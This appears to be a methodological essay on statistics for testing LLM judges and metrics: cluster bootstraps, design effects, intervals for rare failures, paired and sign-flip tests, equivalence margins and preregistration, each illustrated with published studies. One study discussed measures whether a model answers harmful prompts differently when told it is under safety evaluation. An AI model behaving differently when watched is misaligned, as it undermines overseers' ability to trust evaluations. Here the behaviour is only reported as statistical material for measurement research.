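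That correction applies when the study compares one group of prompts with another. It would be wrong for comparing the four models, because all four answered every prompt and the differences between prompts cancel. Similarly, if every case in a test of a metric has both target and control edits, the tester can subtract one response from the other within each case, and the dependence between them can make the comparison more precise. A comparison between medical cases and legal cases still needs the correction.

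### The cluster bootstrap

For a plain average, Miller gives a formula that needs no resampling. With N pairs in total, d_cj the difference for edit j of case c, and d̄ the overall average,

SE = (1/N) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_j (d_cj − d̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds up each case's deviations before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other.

Some statistics have no simple formula, such as a judge's sensitivity at whichever cut-off gives an invariance of 0.90. For these, testers can use the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole cases:

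1. Compute the statistic on the full data.
2. Draw as many cases as the data contain, with replacement. Some cases will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. For each case drawn, take everything that belongs to it: the original, all its target and control edits, both presentation orders, all repeated runs and every judge's verdicts.
4. Give each draw a new identifier, so that a case drawn twice counts as two cases.
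5. Recompute the statistic from the beginning, including any cut-off chosen from the data.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) follows this procedure with 20 items, including all 84 generations of an item each time it is drawn. Twenty items is very few for a bootstrap, which can make the intervals unreliable. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps the two presentation orders of a task together. Weng and colleagues resample whole items in their test of safety judges, where each item has three identical reruns and five rewrites of the policy. To compare two judges, the tester should use the same draws for both to preserve the pairing.

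Some researchers also resample the edits or runs within each drawn case. For an average over cases, this counts part of the variation twice, because the case averages already vary with the edits the tester happened to make. In the 40-case example, this second stage would make the interval about 8% too wide, which is a much smaller error than resampling single pairs would cause.

### Choosing what to resample

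Cases are not always independent. Ten summaries of one news article share its facts and difficulty, and 50 questions built from one template share its wording. The right unit is the largest group that the tester collected separately and whose members share something that could affect the result. If the tester would need a new article to get one more independent observation, then articles are the unit, and each article drawn comes with all its summaries and their edits.

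*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models warn people about rental scams. It used 300 conversations, made by putting 20 fictional rental settings through 15 variations each, and calculated intervals by resampling the settings rather than the conversations. Three of the 15 variations were legitimate, and GPT-4o wrongly intervened in 12 of those 60 conversations, or 20%, with an interval of 5% to 40%. Treating the 60 as independent would have given about 10% to 30%. The published interval is what one would expect if GPT-4o had intervened in all three legitimate versions of four settings and in none of the others. In that case, the 60 conversations carry no more information than 20 would.

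Resampling whole groups can also narrow an interval. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in half of the 240 scam conversations. Resampling whole groups gives an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, while treating the conversations as independent gives 43.7% to 56.3%. Every setting contains the same 12 variations of a scam, so a model that reacts to some variations and ignores others will intervene at much the same rate in every setting.

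Grouping questions by a shared label doesn't always give the right unit of analysis. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, covers 14 subjects. Kotawala checked whether it was large enough to separate models with neighbouring ranks, and found it too small for four of nine pairs. Treating subjects as clusters raised that number to six. Six is the right figure for someone who wants to know which model would do better in subjects outside the benchmark. It is too high for someone interested only in these 14 subjects, because their differences in difficulty are part of what the benchmark measures.

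Groups may also cross instead of nesting. If a tester fills each of ten templates with facts from each of 50 documents, every text shares a template with some texts and a document with others. Resampling only the documents then doesn't account for the dependence between texts that share a template. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation. Its bootstrap resamples whole sets of runs but doesn't jointly resample the many cases those sets share.

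Even when the correct unit is clear, software can resample the wrong one. Bellibatlu and colleagues' program used to read each item's source from the item's name. For two of their four tasks, the names didn't identify the source, so the program resampled items and labelled the result as if it had resampled sources. It now reads a recorded source identifier and stops if one is missing.

### When cases keep different numbers of edits

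Testers discard faulty edits, so some cases end up with more pairs than others. Suppose 20 long answers keep ten edits each and 20 short answers keep two each. A judge catches 80% of the errors in the long answers and 40% in the short ones. Its sensitivity is 73% over all 240 pairs, but 60% if the tester computes a rate for each case and averages those rates.

Both figures are correct. The first is the share of surviving edits that the judge catches, and the second is its probability of catching a random edit of a randomly chosen case. Chen and colleagues define sensitivity by drawing a case and an edit at random, which gives each case equal weight. Equal weighting is usually better, because the number of surviving edits depends on the editing model and the filters, not on how often such a text turns up in use. But it adds noise, because a case with one surviving edit counts as much as a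 case with ten.

Pooling also makes the design effect larger when some cases have more edits than others. The formula then uses Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ in place of m, where mᵢ is the number of edits in case i. For these 40 cases, this is 8.67, although the average number of edits is six. With an ICC of 0.4, the design effect is 4.07 instead of 3, and the 240 pairs provide about as much information as 59 independent pairs.

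In a cluster bootstrap, the total number of pairs changes from draw to draw, so the tester has to recompute the denominator each time. Xu and colleagues do this for the share of interventions in which a model identified the right problem. They leave out any draw in which the model never intervened, since the share is then undefined.

Neither weighting corrects for filters that removed mostly subtle errors, and no interval will reflect that loss.

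### How much wider the intervals become

In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models each proposed an experiment for each of 200 small groups of related papers. A judge compared every pair of proposals for a group, which gave 1,200 comparisons, each made in both orders. Wang and colleagues merged the two orders into one result, since counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample. But the six comparisons for a group still share four proposals, so one poor proposal can lose three comparisons. Resampling groups of papers instead of comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, about as much as losing between a fifth and two fifths of the data would. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws because the gaps between the models were large.

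The table compares this with other measurements. A ratio of 2 means the correct interval is twice as wide as the one that ignores the grouping.

| Study | What the observations share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, DROP | a passage of text | 3.05 |
| Miller, MGSM | a mathematics problem, in ten languages | 1.88 |
| Miller, RACE-H | a passage of text | 1.10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | a programming problem, run five times | 2.05 |
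| Wang and colleagues | a group of papers | 1.11 to 1.27 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three, which explains part of the difference between them.

Zhou and colleagues got this result from 99 problems, with a median ICC of 0.744. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so the later runs added little. The design effect predicts a ratio of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99. Their bootstrap also resampled runs in a second stage, which probably explains most of the gap between 1.99 and 2.05. With the correct intervals, 12 of 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

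Zhou and colleagues also show that the same pooled interval is 1.96 times too wide for someone who cares only about those 99 problems. The difficulty of the problems is then fixed, so only the variation between runs adds uncertainty. In the 40-case example, a tester who cares only about those 40 cases and treats the edits as a random sample of possible edits would use a standard error of √(0.216/240) = 0.030, which gives an interval of 0.041 to 0.159. Testers should therefore state whether their interval applies only to the cases they tested or to similar cases in general.

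The correction made little difference to JudgeSense, the test of reworded judge instructions by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Its 250 summaries came from 92 documents, and its 250 relevance questions came from 50 topics. Resampling documents and topics instead of items widened the intervals by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the intervals were only 1.6 to 2.6 points wide, so one could have grown by as much as 14%.

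The choice of judges was a far bigger source of uncertainty in that study. Resampling documents gives an interval of 16.7 to 19.1 points for the loss of agreement on coherence ratings, but that interval describes the average for these particular judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report a standard error clustered by the judges' developers. With six developers, it implies an interval of roughly 11 to 25 points for judges in general.

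Some recent work still resamples single outcomes. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studies how the everyday wording of medical questions changes a model's diagnoses. Its bootstrap treats every combination of question and run as exchangeable, as if any outcome could stand in for any other. But a hard question is still hard on the next run, so two runs of one question give less information than one run each of two questions. If runs of the same question were as alike as those of Zhou and colleagues, then with five runs per question the bootstrap would give intervals half as wide as they should be for new questions.

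The choice of unit is unlikely to overturn the largest effects that Li and colleagues report. For example, hiding the multiple-choice options lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 22.2 points on 949 exam questions. On 921 harder questions, accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, and the choice of unit could determine whether the data support an effect that small.

### Kinds of edit are a sample too

When each case has six edits, they are usually the same six kinds in every case, such as deleting a hedge or changing a number. Resampling cases keeps those six kinds fixed, so it shows how the result might change with new cases but not with other kinds of edit.

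Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment. Two researchers want to know whether people do better on a language task with nouns or with verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. One finds a significant advantage for nouns, the other for verbs. Both may be right about the words they tested. They go wrong by generalizing to all nouns and verbs from a calculation that allows only for differences between people.

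In a test of a metric, the cases correspond to the people and the kinds of edit to the words. With n cases and k kinds of edit, each applied once to every case, the variance of the average drop is

σ_case²/n + σ_kind²/k + σ_rest²/(nk)

Suppose that in the 40-case example, the total variance of 0.36 consists of 0.144 from cases, 0.036 from kinds of edit and 0.180 from everything else. Kinds of edit account for only a tenth of the total, but because there are only six of them, they contribute the most to the variance of the average, which is 0.0036 + 0.0060 + 0.00075. The standard error is therefore 0.102, and the interval runs from −0.099 to 0.299. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error would be 0.077, which is too large to show that a drop of 0.10 extends to new kinds of edit.

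For example, Chen and colleagues found that judges catch wider claims more often than stronger ones. They resampled whole cases to get their interval for the gap, which was the right way to account for how the gap might vary with new sentences. But they had only four kinds of edit that widened a claim and three that strengthened one. There are 35 ways to split seven kinds into groups of four and three. Based on the published rate for each kind, three of those splits, including the real one, give a gap at least as large in the same direction. A gap of this size would therefore appear about 9% of the time if the grouping made no difference.

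Chen and colleagues report p < 0.002 from a test that shuffled the labels "wider" and "stronger". There are only 35 ways to split the seven kinds of edit between the two labels, so shuffling whole kinds can't produce a p-value below about 0.029. They must have shuffled something smaller, such as individual pairs. The gap is therefore well supported for these seven kinds of edit, but much less so for wider and stronger claims in general.

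Testers can allow for this with a random-effects model, which estimates the variance from each source and includes it in the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions and clusters as random effects, and shows that Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of its model. Testers can add kinds of edit as another random effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to generated text, and warns that a tester with one output per prompt can mistake the randomness of generation for an effect of the prompt. Similarly, a tester with only one wording of an edit can mistake the effect of that wording for an effect of the edit.

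Six or seven kinds of edit are too few to estimate the variance between kinds well. A tester who wants to generalise should therefore use many kinds, even if each case then gets only a few. The model that writes the edits is also a fixed choice, and it can shift detection rates, as it did in tests by Hassell and colleagues. Instead of generalising, a tester can limit the claim. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, say that their five templates per task are a fixed set and that their results describe sensitivity only to those rewordings.

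## When bootstrap intervals and significance tests mislead

Resampling whole cases accounts for the similarity between edits of the same case, but the percentile interval it produces can still be badly wrong. Resamples contain only cases from the original sample, so a failure too rare to appear in that sample can't appear in any resample.

### Rare failures

Suppose a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit in all 40 cases, with one edit per case. Every resample also has 0 flips, so the percentile interval for the flip rate runs from 0 to 0, as if 40 cases had proved that the judge never flips. But a judge with a true flip rate of 5% would get through 40 cases without a flip 13% of the time. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample with no flips has a 5% chance of occurring:

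(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

The bootstrap interval is only slightly better when the sample contains one failure instead of none. If one of 20 cases fails, about 36% of resamples, or (19/20)^20, leave that case out, so their failure rate is zero. The percentile interval runs from 0 to 15%, while the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%.

Drawing more resamples doesn't solve the problem. If the true flip rate is 3%, 30% of samples of 40 cases contain no flips. Each of those samples gives an interval of 0 to 0, which misses the true rate, so the coverage of this "95%" interval can't exceed 70%.

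### Coverage in simulations

Researchers measure coverage by simulating many datasets with a known true value, building an interval from each and counting how often the intervals contain that value. Dong (2026) did this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a study of how well language models find faults in code that another model wrote. Dong built percentile intervals by resampling whole programming problems. When the true rate was 3%, the intervals contained it about 80% of the time with 56 problems and 89% with 143. Coverage was close to 95% at the higher rates behind the study's main results. Dong also tried and discarded two methods for paired differences, which had coverage of only 42% and 8%.

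Resampling at the wrong level is a more serious error. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated tests of AI agents that operate phone apps. Each app had several tasks, each task had several configurations (such as different data or screen themes), and the agent ran each configuration several times. Intervals that resampled only the runs covered the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding tasks raised it to 95%. In a test of a metric, the tasks correspond to cases, so a tester who resamples only a judge's repeated verdicts makes the same mistake as resampling only the runs. The simulation treated the apps as fixed, so the 95% figure applies only to the average over those apps.

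The right level to resample may also have too few units. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 40 tasks at a time, from fewer and fewer repositories, and resampled whole repositories to get an interval for the score on all 500 tasks.

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.91 |
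| 4 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.00 |

With only one repository, resampling by repository gives the same sample every time, so the interval has zero width. Ignoring the repositories gave a coverage of 0.83 in that case, much better than the usual correction of resampling by repository. Some of the shortfall in coverage in the other rows comes from bias, because drawing repositories with equal probability shifted the average score by 3 to 4 points.

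Even with 20 cases and no rare events, percentile intervals are about 9% too narrow, for two reasons. Cases vary less around their own average than around the true one, which multiplies the interval's width by √(19/20). The method also doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only 20 cases, whereas a t-interval does so by using a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96.

### One result with p-values of 0.025 and 0.18

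*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* shows how much a result can depend on the statistical method when cases are few and failures rare. The study gave 20 items to a base model and its instruction-tuned version, partly to test whether instruction tuning changed how the model responded to being told that a prompt was part of a safety evaluation. For harmful answers, the estimated change in log-odds was −0.99, with a standard error of 0.44 that allowed for grouping by item, which gives p = 0.025 assuming a normal distribution.

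The authors also ran a studentised bootstrap, which divides each resample's deviation from the original estimate by that resample's own standard error:

t\* = (β\* − β) / SE\*

The p-value is the share of resamples in which t\* is at least as far from zero as the original β/SE. It was 0.18.

The paper treats the p-value of 0.025 as its main result. It argues that some resamples contain almost no harmful answers, which makes the standard error unstable and inflates t\*. It also reports that the estimate kept its sign in 99.5% of the refitted models. The first test was chosen in advance, so 0.025 was not picked for being the smaller p-value.

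Their diagnosis of the bootstrap is reasonable, but the same sparse data also undermine the p-value of 0.025. Of the tuned model's 48 harmful answers, 29 came from one item, and 12 of the 20 items produced none. A quarter of the resamples had a standard error above 0.73. With a standard error of 0.73 instead of the original 0.44, the same estimate would have a p-value of 0.18. Even with 0.44, using the t distribution for 20 items raises the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.037.

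The stable sign across resamples adds little, because it is another way of reporting that a percentile interval excludes zero, and percentile intervals are unreliable for data like these. The 99.5% figure also leaves out 26 of the 1,000 resamples, in which the model could not be fitted. Counting those against the result lowers the figure to about 97%. Reporting both p-values was good practice, but making 0.025 the main one overstates the evidence, which suggests a direction but with uncertain statistical support.

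### Better intervals for a rate

Several methods avoid the collapse at zero. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, contains every rate that would not make the observed count too extreme. The Wilson interval approximates it with a formula, where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of observations and z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson formula pulls the centre of the interval towards one half, as if the tester had seen about four more cases, half of them failures. D'Oro and colleagues found that with only three runs per configuration, Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval (p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained it 25% of the time.

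*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies the same idea to the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. The table uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, and assumes one edit per case.

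| Method | 0 failures in 40 cases | 1 failure in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 15.0% |
| Bootstrap with two artificial cases | 0 to 7.1% | 0 to 22.7% |
| Wilson | 0 to 8.8% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact, two-sided | 0 to 8.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The last three methods agree closely, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the first.

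#### Several edits per case

When each case has several edits, a tester can use an adjusted sample size in the Wilson formula. Anglin divides the number of observations by the design effect, then multiplies by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t distribution for the number of cases. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict after 190 of 200 harmless edits, ten to each of 20 cases, with an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 200 edits count as 71, and the t adjustment reduces this to 63. The interval for invariance is 86.6% to 98.2%, compared with 91.0% to 97.3% if the tester treats all 200 edits as independent.

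This adjustment fails when there are no flips, because the ICC is then impossible to estimate. A cautious tester can instead count the cases with at least one flip. If 0 of 40 cases have one, the upper bound on the share of cases with a flip is 7.2%. The average flip rate can't be higher than this share, so the same bound applies to it.

Anglin also compared two bootstraps on simulated texts from 20 people, with about 30 texts each. Intervals from resampling whole people covered the true value 91.7% of the time. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person, covered it 94.7% of the time. The hierarchical version seems to do better because two errors cancel. Its second stage counts some of the variation twice, which makes the interval about 11% too wide in this simulation, while having only 20 people makes it about 9% too narrow. With three texts per person, the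 second stage adds about 22% to the width, and Anglin found the intervals too wide, so good coverage in one design doesn't guarantee good coverage in another.

Both of those bootstraps included an artificial person with one success and one failure. This protects less than it appears to when each case has many edits. Suppose 40 cases with six edits each produce no flips. The artificial case contributes only 2 of the 242 outcomes, and resampling whole cases gives an upper limit of about 1.3%. That is close to the exact limit for 240 independent edits (1.5%) and far below the one for 40 independent cases (8.8%), so it is much too low if edits of the same case tend to flip together.

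#### Bayesian models and leaving cases out

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for small tests. In its simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favours that model because the data were simulated from the model's own assumptions and priors. But when Bowyer and colleagues changed how they generated the data and kept the uniform prior, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of ordinary intervals.

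A Bayesian model can also understate uncertainty if it leaves out variation that affects the result. In the 20-item study, a Bayesian model gave an interval of −1.80 to −0.51 for the change in harmful answers, while the ordinary interval that allowed for grouping was wider, at about −1.85 to −0.13. The Bayesian model let items differ in how often they produced harmful answers, but not in how much mentioning an evaluation changed that frequency. The result depends on this second kind of variation, so the narrower interval is not more trustworthy.

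Economists have studied the same problem for groups such as states or companies. Standard intervals can be unreliable when groups are few or very unequal, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022). A common remedy is the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one group at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. In simulations for *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), the jackknife was always much better than the standard and bootstrap methods, but it could still produce far too many false positives when only a few groups had received the treatment. A tester comparing 37 medical cases with three legal ones would face that situation.

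The jackknife is also useful as a diagnostic. In the 20-item study, refitting the model without the item that accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers would show how much the result depends on that item.

#### More cases

An interval computed from the sample alone can't account for variation the sample doesn't contain. Qiu therefore estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) from earlier results on ten other systems and widened the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository.

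The borrowed figure has to be appropriate for the score being measured. On variants of school mathematics problems, the same correction worked for success on a single attempt. But for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the corrected intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time when the problems came from ten templates.

Collecting more varied cases is safer when the budget allows. Qiu measured about the same precision with 40 tasks from two repositories as with 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

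### Comparing paired results

Checking whether two judges' intervals overlap is a common way to compare them, but an overlap doesn't settle whether the judges differ. Suppose judge A catches 70 of 100 errors and judge B catches 80 of the same 100. The Wilson intervals are 60.4% to 78.1% and 71.1% to 86.7%, which overlap even though the judges may differ.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of significance even for independent samples. Two 95% intervals of equal width that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so requiring a gap is far stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold. For paired results, the overlap check also ignores how often the judges agreed on the same case. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, therefore recommend a paired test such as McNemar's when there is one yes-or-no pair per case.

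McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two results differ. If b cases favour one judge and c favour the other, and the judges are equally good, each of these cases is like a coin toss. The exact p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c))

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses, and p is capped at 1. If only judge B catches 12 of the errors and only judge A catches 2, then p = 0.013. If those numbers are 20 and 10, the totals are still 80 and 70, but p = 0.099. The two separate intervals are identical in both situations, so they can't distinguish them.

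McNemar's test can also compare one judge's verdicts before and after an edit, but it detects only a net change. If a harmless edit turns ten passes into fails and ten fails into passes, the test gives p = 1, even though the judge changed 20 verdicts. A tester who wants to measure invariance needs the flip rate as well.

#### Flipping signs by case

When cases have several edits, McNemar's test treats related changes as independent. A sign-flip test avoids this by averaging the changes within each case to get one number per case. It then reverses the signs of these averages in every possible combination. If the edit has no effect, and a rise is as likely as an equal fall, all the combinations are equally likely. The p-value is the share of combinations whose overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

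In one example from Dong's study, the methods disagree. An LLM auditor read 32 faulty programs, written for 19 problems whose descriptions mostly left the correct behaviour open. It diagnosed none of the faults. After a model added a rule to each description, the auditor diagnosed 9 of the 32, all from just five problems.

| Method | Result for the 28-point gain |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap by problem | 95% interval from 7.7 to 51.4 points |
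| McNemar, by program | p = 0.0039 |
| Sign-flip, by problem | p = 0.0625 |

The bootstrap interval excludes zero almost automatically. No program got a worse result, so no resample can show a loss, and a resample shows exactly zero only if it includes none of the five successful problems. The chance of that is (14/19)^19, or 0.3%. McNemar's test treats the nine successes as independent, although they come from only five problems. The sign-flip result is the most credible, and Dong also considers it the informative one.

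If only k cases change, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/2^k. Five changed cases therefore can't reach 0.05, and six can reach 0.031 only if they all change in the same direction. In the 20-item study, the tuned model gave fewer harmful answers under one description of the prompt than under another for six items, and an equal number for the other 14. The published p-value of 0.024 is lower than an exact test by item can give with six changed items, so it must come from an approximation. The exact value of 0.031 is still below 0.05, but it would have been above 0.05 if one fewer item had changed.

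The sign-flip test gives a p-value but no estimate of how large the effect is. With few cases, it will also miss many real effects.

### Showing that a metric did not react

A non-significant change after a control edit doesn't show that a metric is invariant, because the test may have had too few cases. In another result from Dong's study, adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions made it flag 7 more of 56 correct programs, a rise of 12.5 points, and it still flagged every program it had flagged before. The 95% interval, −3.6 to 26.8 points, includes zero, but it also includes increases of more than 25 points, so it doesn't show that the sentence caused no extra false alarms. Dong had set no margin for a negligible change and so doesn't claim that the two versions are equivalent.

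The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the change is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no change. The tester sets a margin δ, the largest change that would be harmless in practice, and then tries to reject both a rise of δ or more and a fall of δ or more. Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose a paraphrase lowers a judge's score by 0.05 points on average in 40 cases, with a standard error of 0.10, and the equivalence margin is 0.2 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.12. The change is not significant, but equivalence isn't shown either, because the interval extends past −0.2. With 80 cases and the same average and spread, the interval would be about −0.17 to 0.07, which is within the margin and would show equivalence.

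An average near zero can hide large changes in both directions, so a tester should also set a limit for the flip rate. A flip rate can't be negative, so only the upper bound matters. Usami and colleagues tested judges this way on identical answers, and 0 preferences in 102 comparisons met a limit of 5%. If there are no flips, 59 independent cases are enough for that limit, but 40 are not. Ku and Siddiqui similarly warn that after 30 repeated runs of a model with no change in the decision, the two-sided Wilson interval still extends to 11.35%.

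The margin has to depend on how the metric will be used. If a team chooses between models that differ by 0.3 points, a judge whose scores shift by 0.2 points when the layout changes could distort many of the team's decisions. A margin of 0.05 would suit that team better but would require many more cases.

Ku and Siddiqui apply the same reasoning to claims that an effect exists. They require the lower end of the interval to exceed a practical threshold, so that a detectable but trivial change doesn't count. When a result doesn't meet their criteria, they call it inconclusive rather than treating it as evidence of no effect.

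### Testing many kinds of edit

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If a metric responds to none of five kinds of edit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 34 kinds, the number of templates in the test by Sai and colleagues, the chance is 83%.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method starts with the same limit but relaxes it step by step. With five tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

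| Edit | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Insert a negation | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| Swap a name | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 |
| Remove a hedge | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 |
| Add an intensifier | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, four of these five results would count as significant. Bonferroni keeps only the first, while Holm keeps three. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values. Bonferroni is easier to apply to intervals, though, since a tester with five comparisons can report 99% intervals instead of 95% ones.

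Neither correction fixes p-values that were wrong to begin with. If a tester treats 240 related edits as independent, the p-values may be a hundred times too small, and dividing the significance threshold by five will not make up for that.

Strict significance thresholds also require enough cases. In one study, Dong corrected for 16 comparisons, which gave a threshold of 0.0031. A sign-flip test can't produce a p-value that low unless at least ten cases change. Two of the 16 comparisons met the threshold, but Dong notes that both measured the same effect in overlapping groups.

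Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A tester who reports whichever kinds of edit turned out significant needs a correction. No correction is needed if a metric must pass an equivalence test for every kind of control edit before release, because a metric that exceeds the margin for even one kind has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

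### Fixing the rules before seeing the scores

A correction for five tests assumes that only five were run. If the tester also tried three cut-offs and two ways of excluding bad edits, there were up to 30 possible analyses, and the reported one may be the most favorable.

Changing the rule for when a response counts as a detection can reverse a conclusion. Dong compared the standard auditor with a stronger model from the company whose model had written the code. The stronger model caught 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs when only findings marked serious enough to block the code counted, but 24.6 points more when any finding counted. Its false alarms also went from well below the standard auditor's to well above them. Someone choosing the rule after seeing the results could have presented either model as the better one. Dong had fixed the first rule in advance and labels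 the second exploratory.

Exclusions can bias a result even when each one is justified. Suppose a judge catches 60 of 100 target edits. The tester rereads the 40 it missed, finds that 10 were faulty and removes them, which raises the judge's sensitivity from 60% to 67%. But if a quarter of the 60 caught edits were also faulty, removing those would bring sensitivity back to 60%. The tester should therefore check the edits before running the judge, or at least without knowing which ones it missed.

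A rule fixed in advance can also catch a broken test that happens to support the tester's hypothesis. In another part of Dong's work, a model rated whether problem descriptions were ambiguous, both for faults that auditors had missed and for faults they had caught. It rated the missed faults 54 points more ambiguous. But 42 of the 53 entries for caught faults lacked the evidence the model needed, and it answered "cannot tell" for all 42. Dong had decided beforehand to reject the ratings if more than a third were "cannot tell", and so rejected the first figure. After a repair and a new run, the difference was 20 points.

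Before running the metric, a tester should write down which kinds of edit to test, what to exclude, how large a change counts as a response, what margin counts as negligible, what to resample and which significance test to use. The tester may need to change these choices later, but should then report when they made each change and which results they had already seen.

A test chosen in advance can still be unreliable. Dong's registered criterion for the added rules was that the bootstrap interval should exclude zero, and the result met it with successes on only five problems. A tester can find such weaknesses beforehand by simulating data with the planned number of cases and edits per case, and with rare failures. If the planned test detects an effect in much more than 5% of simulations that contain no effect, the tester needs to replace it before seeing the real scores.
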